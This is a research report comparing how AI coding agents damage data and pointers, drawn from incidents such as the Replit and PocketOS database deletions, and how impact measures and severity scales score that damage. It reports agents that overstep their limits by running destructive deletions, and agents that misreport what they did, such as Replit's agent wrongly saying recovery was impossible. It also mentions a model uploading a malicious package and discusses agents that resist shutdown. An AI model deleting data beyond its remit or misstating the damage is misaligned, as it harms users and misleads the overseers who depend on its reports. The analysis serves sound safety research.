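People make the same kind of mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a Railway database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same path. On April 13, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, the customer sent a volumeDelete request for one of them, but chose the one with the live data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent.

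### Were the first accounts too pessimistic?

The first accounts of the losses at Replit and PocketOS made them sound more permanent than they were. Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were "gone", although he allowed that Railway might recover them.

Grigorev's case is less clear, because he already had his data back when he published his account. People were discussing it on March 6, a week after the restoration (dsr12, 2026, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*). But Grigorev's post on X, reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, mentions the lost database and snapshots without saying that AWS had restored them. Readers had to open the linked article to find out. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its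 database and snapshots* also has the loss in its headline and the "happy ending of sorts" only in the line below.

The pessimism may have been justified when files disappeared from personal computers. Gupta and the user with the 883 images report no recovery, and the owner of the .git folder was safe only because of earlier snapshots. A likely reason for the difference is that hosting companies keep copies their customers can't see, while a personal computer usually has only the copies its owner arranged. The cases are too few to establish this, but they suggest that graders should ask the hosting company before recording a deleted database as permanently lost.

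Incident databases can preserve early reports of data loss even after the data is recovered. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports and describes them with AI-generated text. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The AI Incident Database's title for the Replit case still refers to "Loss of Production Data". A researcher who used these descriptions to count permanent losses could easily include both production databases, even though their owners got them back.

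### How agents judged their own damage

Agents misjudged their damage in both directions. While working, they mistook harmful steps for successes, as when Gemini CLI treated an empty folder as a sign of progress. After users confronted them, they tended to describe the damage as permanent. Replit's agent was wrong about this, and PocketOS's agent called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Gemini CLI also called its failure irreversible, which may have been true, but it couldn't check because, by its own account, it couldn't search outside the project folder.

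These confessions are weak evidence about the damage. The users already feared that their data was gone, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cites studies that found agents can be sycophantic, meaning they try to please the user. An agent might therefore agree, without checking, that the data is lost. This explanation is possible, but it can't be tested using any of the incidents.

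In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's case, one commenter argued that an agent asked to explain its mistake can only act out how a person might answer. Another replied that it can still reread the record of its session, faster than a person could. Both points seem right. The record may show which commands the agent ran and which ones failed, but it usually can't show whether a hosting company has another copy of the data. An agent's account of what it did therefore deserves more weight than its prediction of what someone can recover.

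Vanlightly doubts that an agent should attempt a repair when its information about the files is no longer accurate, because it could easily cause more damage. The Replit case supports this, since Lemkin recovered the data by ignoring the agent's advice. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

### Which incidents become public

We can't tell from these cases how often agents cause each kind of damage, because a lost database makes a dramatic story, while less noticeable damage to pointers mostly goes unreported. None of the cases involves a changed address record, a redirected link or a deleted branch, but that is poor evidence that such damage is rare.

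Publicity may also affect what people recover. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, and Railway's chief executive became personally involved. When antjanlaban asked for help after sending the same kind of request, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The support thread later closed automatically, and it does not show whether the data was recovered. If Railway also had disaster backups of that volume, as Abdelwahab's description suggests, the employee may have been wrong that the data could not be recovered, as Replit's agent was.

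Most of the detailed accounts come from individuals and small companies. Large companies may have more reason to keep the details private. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that an AWS outage in December 2025 happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Amazon blamed "user error". Neither description is detailed enough to classify the damage.

In the table, "none reported" means that the account mentions no recovery, although someone may have managed one later.

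| Case | Step that did the damage | What it damaged | First public account | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably "npm run db:push" | Data | Lemkin said the agent had deleted the whole database | Lemkin used Replit's rollback by the next day |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Moving files to a folder that didn't exist | Data, through a wrong path | Gupta said the files were gone | None reported |
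| Cursor, 883 images | Giving every file the same name | Data, through wrong names | The user reported an irreversible loss | None reported |
| Cursor, C: drive | A folder deletion with misplaced quotation marks | Data, through a wrong path | The user reported losing about 200 gigabytes | The user reinstalled Windows |
| Gemini CLI, .git folder | Deleting the folder during a repair | Data and pointers | kingarrrt reported that snapshots had prevented a loss | The user had ZFS snapshots |
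| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | "terraform destroy" with a replaced state file | Data, and access to its backups | Grigorev said the database and snapshots were gone | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A "volumeDelete" request | Data, and access to its backups | Crane said three months of data were gone | Railway restored the data about two days later |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Uploading a malicious package | Neither, but it created a harmful registry entry | Anthropic disclosed the upload | No lost data to recover |

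## How do formal measures of an agent's impact score the two?

The owners of the lost databases judged the damage afterward, but some AI safety researchers have tried to score damage in a way that an agent can take into account before it acts. Their formulas, called impact measures, score how much an agent's action changes what people or agents can still do in the world. No published measure seems to treat lost pointers as a separate case, so scoring the loss of a pointer means applying a general formula to a small example.

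### Why researchers wanted a general penalty

Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can under a rule its designer wrote. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that isn't necessary for reaching its goal. Her example is a robot that breaks a vase it could easily have gone around.

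A designer could add a penalty for each vase, but nobody can list everything an agent might break. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, quote an earlier explanation by Amodei and colleagues: an objective that covers only one aspect of the world implies indifference to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus and should avoid deleting files unnecessarily. They propose subtracting a general penalty from the reward:

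total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state deviates from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase because the shortcut gains it very little. It still breaks eggs when someone wants an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The formula is meant to guide an agent's actions, so using d to grade a mistake afterwards extends its intended use.

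### Counting changed bytes

The simplest choice for d is the number of bytes that changed. Removing a directory entry in FAT changes about 32 bytes, while overwriting a 1-gigabyte file changes about a billion, so the second scores roughly 31 million times as high. This ranking is backwards if the large file is a film anyone can download again and the directory entry was the only way to find a company's invoices. A program that tidies a disk by moving files would score higher still, even if it lost nothing.

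Counting lost rows in a database has a similar weakness. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small language models on tasks in nine kinds of database and counted only the losses that remained after an attempted recovery. On Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, it found no permanent loss of protected rows in 432 trials. But the recovery ran seconds after each mistake, so the result doesn't show what would happen if nobody noticed for a month.

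The remaining losses weren't equally serious either. Under default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, but in 215 of these the agent lost only a backup copy of the orders table. Losing a backup makes the next mistake more dangerous, but the orders were still there. A count of rows doesn't capture this difference, because it gives the backup and the original the same weight.

### Compared with what?

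Files change even when an agent does nothing, because colleagues save their work and scheduled jobs delete old logs. An impact measure therefore needs a baseline to separate the agent's effects from everything else. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that the baseline in this literature is often a scenario where the agent does nothing, and that it is used as a reference point for impact, not as a standard of good performance. Three baselines are common, and each can give an agent a bad incentive.

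| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Possible bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The moment the agent began | Stopping a colleague from deleting an old file |
| Inaction | What would exist if the agent had never acted | Rescuing a file from scheduled deletion, then deleting it again |
| Stepwise inaction | What would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaving a delayed harm to run its course once it has begun |

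Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Most penalties that compared the world with its starting state led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. In another, agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Many agents penalised against the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, saved it, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

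### Relative reachability

A natural way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But any irreversible change then gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to fix this. It compares how easily the agent can reach every possible state:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

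R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. When outcomes are certain, it equals γ to the power of the number of steps needed, where γ is a discount factor of at most one. The agent's current state has reachability 1, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. Because of the "max", the measure counts only losses of reachability, and gains elsewhere don't cancel them.

Suppose a file can be in three states: intact, pointer lost or data destroyed. Either kind of damage takes one step from the intact state. Once the pointer is lost, the data can still be destroyed in one more step, while someone can rebuild the pointer in five. Destruction is final. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

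| Starting from | Intact | Pointer lost | Data destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pointer lost | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Data destroyed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Losing the pointer makes only the intact state harder to reach, so its score is (1 − 0.590)/3 = 0.137. Destroying the data puts two states out of reach and scores (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.633. This order seems sensible, since only the pointer damage can be repaired.

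With γ = 1, the lost pointer scores 0 however long the repair takes, while data loss scores 0.667. With γ below 1, the result depends on what counts as a step. Rebuilding a database index takes one command, and if that counts as one step, the intact state has a reachability of 0.9. If the command runs for six hours and each minute counts as a step, the reachability is practically zero. Krakovna and colleagues note that their measure counts only the time it takes to reach a state, so it treats a very expensive one-step repair as easy.

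### Why an unusable file scores half

If too little information remains for anyone to rebuild the pointer, the user has lost the file just as if the agent had destroyed the data. But relative reachability gives the permanently lost pointer a score of 0.333, about half the 0.633 for destroyed data.

The gap exists because the formula counts every state as an option worth keeping. After the pointer is lost, two of the three states are still reachable, because the file can stay orphaned or the agent can destroy it. After the data is destroyed, only one state is reachable. Of the 0.633 for data loss, 0.3 comes from losing the option of an intact file with a lost pointer, which no user would miss.

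The ratio also depends on how finely one divides the world into states. If "pointer lost" and "data destroyed" become a single state called "unavailable", both kinds of damage score 0.5. If the file can have ten versions, each either usable or orphaned, there are 21 states including destruction. With γ = 1 and free editing between the usable versions, permanent pointer loss scores 19/21, or 0.905, and destruction scores 20/21, or 0.952. The factor of two in the small example is therefore not a general property of pointer damage.

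As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from people's feedback. If all the weight is on the intact state, a pointer that takes five steps to rebuild scores 0.410, while a permanently lost pointer and destroyed data both score 1.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compare how well the agent could achieve various goals, instead of how easily it could reach each state. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals besides the agent's actual task. For each one, the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal i as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

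penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The researchers then divide by a scale, such as the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the result doesn't depend on the units of reward.

In an example with a single auxiliary goal, opening the file gives a one-time reward of 1. If the agent does nothing, it can open the file at the next step, so the value is 0.9. If it breaks the pointer, it needs five more steps, and the value falls to 0.9⁶ = 0.531. If it destroys the data, the value is zero. Breaking the pointer therefore lowers the value by 0.369, and destroying the data lowers it by 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 gives penalties of 0.410 and 1. If nobody can rebuild the pointer, both penalties are 1, which matches the user's loss.

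This agreement comes from choosing a goal that the user cares about, and other goals give different results. The penalties in this table use the version of the measure in Krakovna and colleagues' paper. That version compares the values of the two states directly and gives the same 0.410 and 1 for opening the file.

| Auxiliary goal | Pointer lost, rebuilt in five steps | Data destroyed |
|---|---|---|
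| Open the file | 0.410 | 1 |
| Open a different file | 0 | 0 |
| Count the files in the folder | 0.410 | 0, if the overwritten file keeps its name |
| Erase the content for good | 0 | 0.1 |

The order is reversed for the third goal, because counting files needs only their names. The last row has a penalty of 0.1 because destroying the data makes that goal easier to achieve, and the measure penalises gains as well as losses.

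Turner and colleagues penalise gains so that an agent isn't rewarded for resisting correction. An agent that avoids being switched off stays able to pursue every goal, so a measure that counted only losses would give it no penalty. Penalising gains could also catch the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded, which destroyed nothing but created new ways to do harm. However, it penalises useful pointers too. A new search index that cuts the time to find a file from five steps to one would score 0.9 − 0.590 = 0.310.

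### Do random goals work?

A designer may not know which goals matter, so Turner and colleagues generated goals at random. They argue that being able to achieve one goal is often linked to being able to achieve others. In their gridworld tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect of pushing a crate into a corner. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used a single random goal in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and their agent still avoided many side effects.

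A measure that averages over random goals won't necessarily score a lost pointer as the user would. Suppose each of the three states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. Its expected long-run reward per step is 3/4 if all three states are reachable, 2/3 if two are, and 1/2 if only one is. Permanently losing the pointer therefore lowers the expected reward by 1/12, while destroying the data lowers it by 1/4, three times as much, although the user has lost the file either way.

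Hand-picked goals can also leave things out. In 42% of the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, the agent harmed something outside the project it was working on, such as system files or the user's own documents. Much of this harm could score zero if the goals covered only the project.

### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the premise that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, weighted by how likely each task is. In the basic version, each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely.

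Rewarding future tasks alone would encourage interference, such as taking food away from someone who is about to eat it. The method therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing during the current task. For each future task, the agent gets credit for doing as well as the imaginary agent, but no extra credit for doing better. When outcomes are certain, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. In the three-state example, an agent earns an average of 0.933 if it leaves the file alone, 0.797 if it loses the pointer and 0.3 if it destroys the data. The shortfalls are again 0.137 and 0.633.

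Weights are easier to choose in this version, because the designer can estimate how likely each task is. Suppose 90% of future tasks require the intact file and 5% require each of the other two states. A permanently lost pointer now scores 0.9 and destroyed data 0.945, so the two are nearly equal. A pointer that takes five steps to rebuild scores 0.369. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these probabilities from human feedback, but they didn't test this.

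### Whose ability counts?

All these formulas measure what the agent can do, and an agent may find a file far more easily than the user can. If an agent moves the invoices to an obscure folder, it can still open them in one step, so the penalty for "open the file" is only 0.1. An accountant who doesn't know about the folder may never find them. Waghmare and Sufi avoid part of this problem by judging whether the person or organisation responsible for the action could reverse it.

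*Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that an agent should consider the future welfare and abilities of others in the same environment. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) add changes to what others know or believe. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards breaks nothing, but the owner no longer knows where the plates are. Pointer damage often has the same effect, leaving the data intact while its users no longer know where it is. An existing method can be extended to avoid some of these effects in certain cases, but the researchers consider the general problem unsolved.

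Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure human ability directly. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the discounted probability that the person achieves it, using a model of how that person behaves. The person's power, in bits, is:

power = log₂ Σ C²

Suppose an accountant has two possible goals, one to open the file and another that succeeds whatever happens. With the file intact, the accountant's power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Losing a pointer that the accountant can rebuild in five steps reduces this by 0.57 bits. Destroying the data removes the whole bit, as does losing a pointer that the accountant doesn't know how to rebuild. The score therefore depends on the user's knowledge, as it should. But Heitzig and Potham want to avoid guessing people's actual goals, so their measure covers a wide range of possible ones. If being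 left with an orphaned file counted as a goal, the accountant would again get credit for a useless option.

### Reach

Relative reachability can distinguish one broken vase from two, but its scores soon level off as the damage grows. Suppose 1,000 invoices can each be intact, orphaned for good or destroyed, and a state is any combination of these. With γ = 1, destroying one invoice makes two thirds of the combinations unreachable and scores 0.667. Destroying two scores 0.889, and destroying ten scores 0.99998, so destroying the other 990 could add almost nothing.

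Attainable utility handles this better if the goals cover the files evenly. With 1,000 goals of the form "open invoice number n", overwriting one invoice scores 0.001. Losing the directory entry for the whole folder delays every goal by five steps and scores 0.410, which is 410 times as much. So losing a repairable pointer can score far higher than destroying a file if enough depends on the pointer.

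Neither formula counts how many people are affected. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power so that losses to those with the least power weigh most:

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum runs over all the people, and ξ controls how much inequality matters. Suppose ξ = 1 and 1,000 people each have one bit of power. If a broken pointer takes that bit from everyone, the total falls by one bit. If it takes the bit from only one person, the total falls by about 0.0014 bits.

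### Damage that nobody notices

A measure that compares the agent's options immediately after an action can miss a loss that comes later. For example, deleting a Git branch looks minor because the agent could restore it straight away, but not after the retention window closes.

To capture delayed effects, the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues uses inaction rollouts. These simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, starting once from the damaged state and once from the baseline. The measure then averages the values over future steps, giving the step k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. For the goal "open the file" with γ = 0.9, a lost pointer that takes five steps to rebuild has these scores:

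| How long someone can still start the repair | Score |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.410 |
| 30 steps | 0.435 |
| 7 steps | 0.692 |
| Not at all | 1 |

Although the paper doesn't mention it, the weights are the probabilities that someone with a 10% chance of noticing the damage at each step will first notice it k steps later. The score is therefore the expected loss if the damage goes unnoticed until then. A grader could use a lower chance for damage that is harder to notice. At 1% per step, the pointer with a 30-step window scores 0.846 instead of 0.435.

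Some rollouts end too early to show a window closing. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' tests looked only as far as the ninth step, so they would miss a window that closes at step 30.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate another weakness of the stepwise baseline. An agent opens the door of a house to go to a shop, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. With a rollout, the agent is penalised for opening the door, because doing nothing afterwards would break the vase. But it gets that penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Similarly, an agent that temporarily redirects "current" to last year's folder could have no incentive to change the link back before the payment program runs that night. Comparing with what would have happened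 if the agent had never acted fixes this, but risks the offsetting seen with the conveyor belt.

### Misdirected pointers

Redirecting the "current" link hardly changes what the agent can do. The agent can still open this year's folder by the folder's own name, or change the link back with one command. Most of the harm comes from what other people and programs do when they follow the link. The measure could count a wrong payment only if the simulated world included the payment program and the goals included keeping the money.

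Measures that only count options can also stay the same when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over future states. If an agent destroyed a vase but made something else available in its place, the agent's empowerment could stay the same. Replacing this year's invoices with last year's is similar. Relative reachability compares each state separately, so it would at least show that one option had become harder to reach.

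A measure that models a person's likely behaviour instead of the best possible response could score a misdirected pointer worse than a missing one. Suppose an accountant wants to read this year's invoices. A missing pointer produces an error message, which may lead the accountant to start a five-step repair, giving a loss of 0.410. If the pointer instead opens a plausible but wrong folder, the accountant has no reason to start the repair, and the loss is 1 while the mistake goes unnoticed. Nobody seems to have tested this on real users.

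### Use with language-model agents

These measures are impractical to compute exactly for an environment as large as an ordinary computer. The exact future-tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, while 1,000 invoices that can each be in one of three conditions have 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures require observing the state of the world, which an agent in an open-ended environment can't fully do.

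Recent systems for language-model agents therefore use rougher scores. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed change before an agent makes it. A person first writes down which tools can undo which others, how confident they are in each entry and how much each undo would lose. POLAR then looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the agent's action. A step with an exact inverse can score up to 1, partial compensation scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the tested version blocked any change that scored below 0.80.

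Under such rules, redirecting a link would probably score near 1, and deleting the only copy of a file would score 0. Rebuilding a deleted index would score in between, depending on the loss the person entered. The scores don't include reach, so 1,000 irreversible deletions get the same score as a single one. A redirected link could pass even if a payment program was about to follow it, unless someone had listed that as an outside effect.

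Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541. The scores measure whether agents completed their tasks, and don't directly measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

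Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple checks. A check could test whether each user can still find and open their own files, so that the penalty would include pointer damage without anyone having to list every possible state.

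## How do existing severity scales and incident taxonomies treat the two?

Companies and regulators rarely use formulas like these. They grade mistakes with severity scales, which are sets of ordered grades, and sort them with incident taxonomies, which are schemes of categories. None of the schemes below has a grade or category for pointers, so the placements of pointer damage are inferences from their definitions. Three mistakes serve as test cases:

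- **Deleted index:** An agent deletes the search index over a company's shared invoices. Every file survives, but searches find nothing until the server rebuilds the index, which takes an hour.
- **Redirected link:** The agent points "current" at last year's folder. Every invoice survives, but staff and the payment program read the wrong ones.
- **Overwritten notes:** The agent overwrites one employee's private notes, which exist nowhere else.

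### Wrong information and unavailable systems

FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security response teams, publishes the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), or CVSS, which security teams commonly use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS measures what an attacker could do with a flaw, so applying it to an agent's mistake means treating the agent as the attacker.

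The score depends partly on damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated None, Low or High. Confidentiality is about who can see information. Integrity is "the trustworthiness and veracity of information", and a system loses it when someone changes data without authorisation. Availability is about whether people can use a system, such as a website or a database.

The overwritten notes are a loss of integrity. The deleted index is mainly a loss of availability, although a strict grader could also count it as a loss of integrity, because the index was itself data and the agent changed it without permission. The redirected link is harder to classify. Every system still runs, but people can no longer trust what they see when they open "current", so integrity seems the better fit even though no invoice changed.

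On this reading, CVSS separates wrong information from unavailable systems but doesn't separate data from pointers. It groups a misdirected pointer with corrupted data, and a missing pointer with outages. This makes some sense, because a misdirected pointer and a corrupted file can both mislead people without producing an error.

The grouping has little effect on the score, though. FIRST sorts combinations of impacts into classes that experts judged to be about equally severe. A High impact on integrity alone is in the same class as a High impact on availability alone, and the published method gives them identical scores, all else being equal. A mistake that makes every file unreachable can therefore score the same as one that corrupts every file.

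The highest class for damage to the flawed system itself requires High impacts on both confidentiality and integrity, so a mistake by an agent that destroyed a company's entire database but revealed nothing would fall into a lower class. This rule may suit attacks, where stolen secrets are often the main harm, but it fits accidents poorly.

A company can adjust a CVSS score by rating how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability. If it rates integrity as High and availability as Low, making files unreachable scores lower than corrupting them. But all three ratings default to High. CVSS doesn't measure how many customers are affected, so that has to be assessed separately.

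### A recovery rating that doesn't change the score

CVSS 4.0 has an optional metric called Recovery, with three values. "Automatic" means the system restores its services by itself, "User" means a person has to intervene, and "Irrecoverable" means the user can't restore them. The deleted index would be rated Automatic if the software detected the loss and rebuilt it, or User if someone had to start the rebuild.

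No value of the metric obviously fits the overwritten notes, because the metric describes how services recover and the file server is working normally. A grader could call the service fully recovered even though the notes are permanently lost.

Even a Recovery value of "Irrecoverable" leaves the score unchanged, because Recovery is a supplemental metric and FIRST excludes supplemental metrics from the calculation. Organisations can decide how much weight to give it, but many may never see a value, since the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) was publishing only the base metrics in 2024.

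This design is defensible, because FIRST describes the supplemental metrics as covering matters extrinsic to the flaw, and whether someone can rebuild an index depends on the owner's backups and software. The argument is weaker for an agent's mistake that has already happened, because the grader can find out what backups the owner had.

### Three ratings instead of one

NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) rates incidents on three separate scales. Functional impact measures how far an organisation can still provide its services. Information impact records whether anyone viewed, took, changed or deleted sensitive information. Recoverability has four grades: Regular, if recovery time is predictable with existing resources; Supplemented, if it is predictable with extra resources; Extended, if it is unpredictable and the organisation needs outside help; and Not Recoverable.

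| Mistake | Functional impact | Information impact | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted index | Low: staff can still open invoices, but less efficiently | None, unless the index itself counts as sensitive | Regular |
| Redirected link | None or Low until the payment program runs | None: no invoice changed | Regular for the link, but perhaps not for wrong payments |
| Overwritten notes | None | Integrity Loss, if the notes were sensitive or proprietary | Not Recoverable |

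The separate ratings work well for the index and the notes, which get nearly opposite grades, but badly for the redirected link, which gets a mild grade in every column until money goes to the wrong supplier. Although NIST's explanation mentions the availability of information, none of its information categories covers content that is intact but unreachable, or content that people have mistaken for something else.

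A careful grader could still catch the problem, because the guide advises considering the likely future impact if nobody contains the incident. For the redirected link, the grader would need to find out which programs will use it tonight.

The ratings also serve a different purpose from a severity grade, because they help a response team decide what to handle first rather than rank incidents by harm. NIST describes an incident with a high functional impact and an easy recovery as an ideal candidate for immediate action, and sees little sense in spending limited resources on a long effort to recover what can't be recovered. A team could therefore be right to repair a broken address record before dealing with a destroyed archive, even if the archive is the greater loss.

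A recoverability grade also needs a date, because the grade can change during an incident. On the first day of the PocketOS incident, Extended would have been correct, since the founder depended on the hosting company and didn't know whether it could help. That grade no longer applied two days later, when the data was back.

NIST has replaced the 2012 guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which drops the tables of categories. It mentions functional impact, data impact and recoverability only as examples of factors an organisation might consider, along with others such as the importance of the affected system. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication to cover them.

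An agent's mistake may not count as an incident under the new document by Nelson and colleagues. It uses a legal definition that covers threats to information "without lawful authority" and violations of law or security policy. If an agent had permission to edit the invoice folder and edited it badly, the mistake might fall outside both parts of the definition.

### Multiplying ranks

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis to find weak points in a product or process. Unlike CVSS and the NIST categories, it has a separate rating for how hard a failure is to detect. An analyst lists the ways the product or process can fail and gives each failure three ranks, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rank means that existing checks are unlikely to catch the failure. The analyst then multiplies the three ranks to get a risk priority number of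 up to 1,000.

The ranks in this table are invented, but they show how the method could treat the test cases:

| Mistake | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted index | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Redirected link | 6 | 3 | 9 | 162 |
| Overwritten notes | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |

The redirected link gets the highest score because it is so hard to notice. The standard objection to multiplying ranks is that they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the products have no clear meaning. Another analyst could agree about the order of severity but use the numbers 2, 3 and 10 instead of 4, 6 and 8. The products would then be 12, 81 and 120, making the overwritten notes the most serious mistake.

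Multiplying the ranks can also give a disastrous failure the same score as a nuisance. A failure ranked 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other two scales scores 40, and so does one ranked 2 for severity and 4 and 5 on the others. In 2019, the main American and German car industry groups replaced multiplication in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

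These objections concern the arithmetic, and the case for rating detection separately still holds. The method also has no rank for recoverability, so the analyst has to account for the difference between an hour's rebuild and a permanent loss in the severity rank.

### When a shared index outranks a lost file

Some recent scales are specific to AI agents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes seven levels for grading the worst thing an agent did during a task. The scale adds detail to security tests that record only whether an attack succeeded.

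| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action that a control blocked |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only the current user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only the current user |
| L4 | Affected another party, an external address or shared state |
| L5 | Expanded someone's privileges, for example by granting access |
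| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions that escalated |

A program assigns the level by checking first for expanded privileges, then for effects beyond the user, and last for reversibility. Reversibility therefore matters only if the damage affects only one user. The deleted index and the redirected link are both L4 because other people share them, while the overwritten notes are L3. Permanently destroying all 1,000 shared invoices would also be L4, the same level as deleting an index that the server rebuilds in an hour.

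In a similar example from the paper's list of tools, rescheduling a calendar event counts as reversible and cancelling one does not, but both are L4 if other people are invited. An agent that moves a shared meeting by an hour could therefore get a higher grade than one that permanently deletes the user's only copy of a file.

Giving weight to effects on others makes sense because nobody can reliably recall a message sent to a stranger, and people who rely on a shared file may act on a change before anyone reverses it. But L4 groups these cases with damage to shared indexes and links that an administrator can repair before anyone uses them.

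Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that reversibility depends on the system. The tests ran on a simulated online drive that keeps no old versions, so even adding text to a file counted as irreversible. On a drive with version history, the same action would be reversible, and the overwritten notes would fall from L3 to L2. Someone therefore has to reclassify every tool for each new system.

The scale would also have to change before it could be applied to accidents. The program counts an action only if it serves the attacker's goal, which separates an attack from the user's ordinary work, so it would score an honest mistake as L0.

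### What the model judges agreed on

Owiredu-Ashley also had three language models grade 188 recorded tasks from plain descriptions of what the agent did. The models had no access to the program's grades or one another's. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

This agreement is limited evidence about reversibility. The program graded 94 of the 188 tasks as L0, 79 as L4, 11 as L3, three as L6 and one as L5. It graded none as L2, so the judges never had to distinguish reversible damage to one user from irreversible damage. The agreement mostly shows that models can distinguish a harmless task from one that affected somebody else.

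All three judges gave L4 to every L6 chain. Owiredu-Ashley treats this as a shared blind spot and concludes that the program is still necessary for detecting escalation. The result comes from only three tasks, and the definition of L6 may partly explain it. In the paper's example chain, an agent sends content to an outsider and then deletes the record of sending it. In the list of tools, sending a message to an outsider is L4 and deleting an email is L3. A judge who graded the steps one at a time would see severity fall, and could reasonably answer L4.

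Recognising chains of events matters for pointer damage because a small mistake with a name can cause data loss a step later. This happened when Gemini CLI moved files to a folder that didn't exist.

### Sorting 547 incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied ordinary use instead of attacks. They started with 16,586 reports that users had posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, about 13 AI models and coding tools. Language models filtered the reports, and three people then confirmed 547 safety failures and sorted them into 33 types. One incident could belong to several types. These three are the closest to damaged data and pointers:

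| Type | Definition in brief | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive operations | Irreversible commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 |
| Environment corruption | Changes that stop a computer, or the automated system for building and releasing software, from working | 24 |
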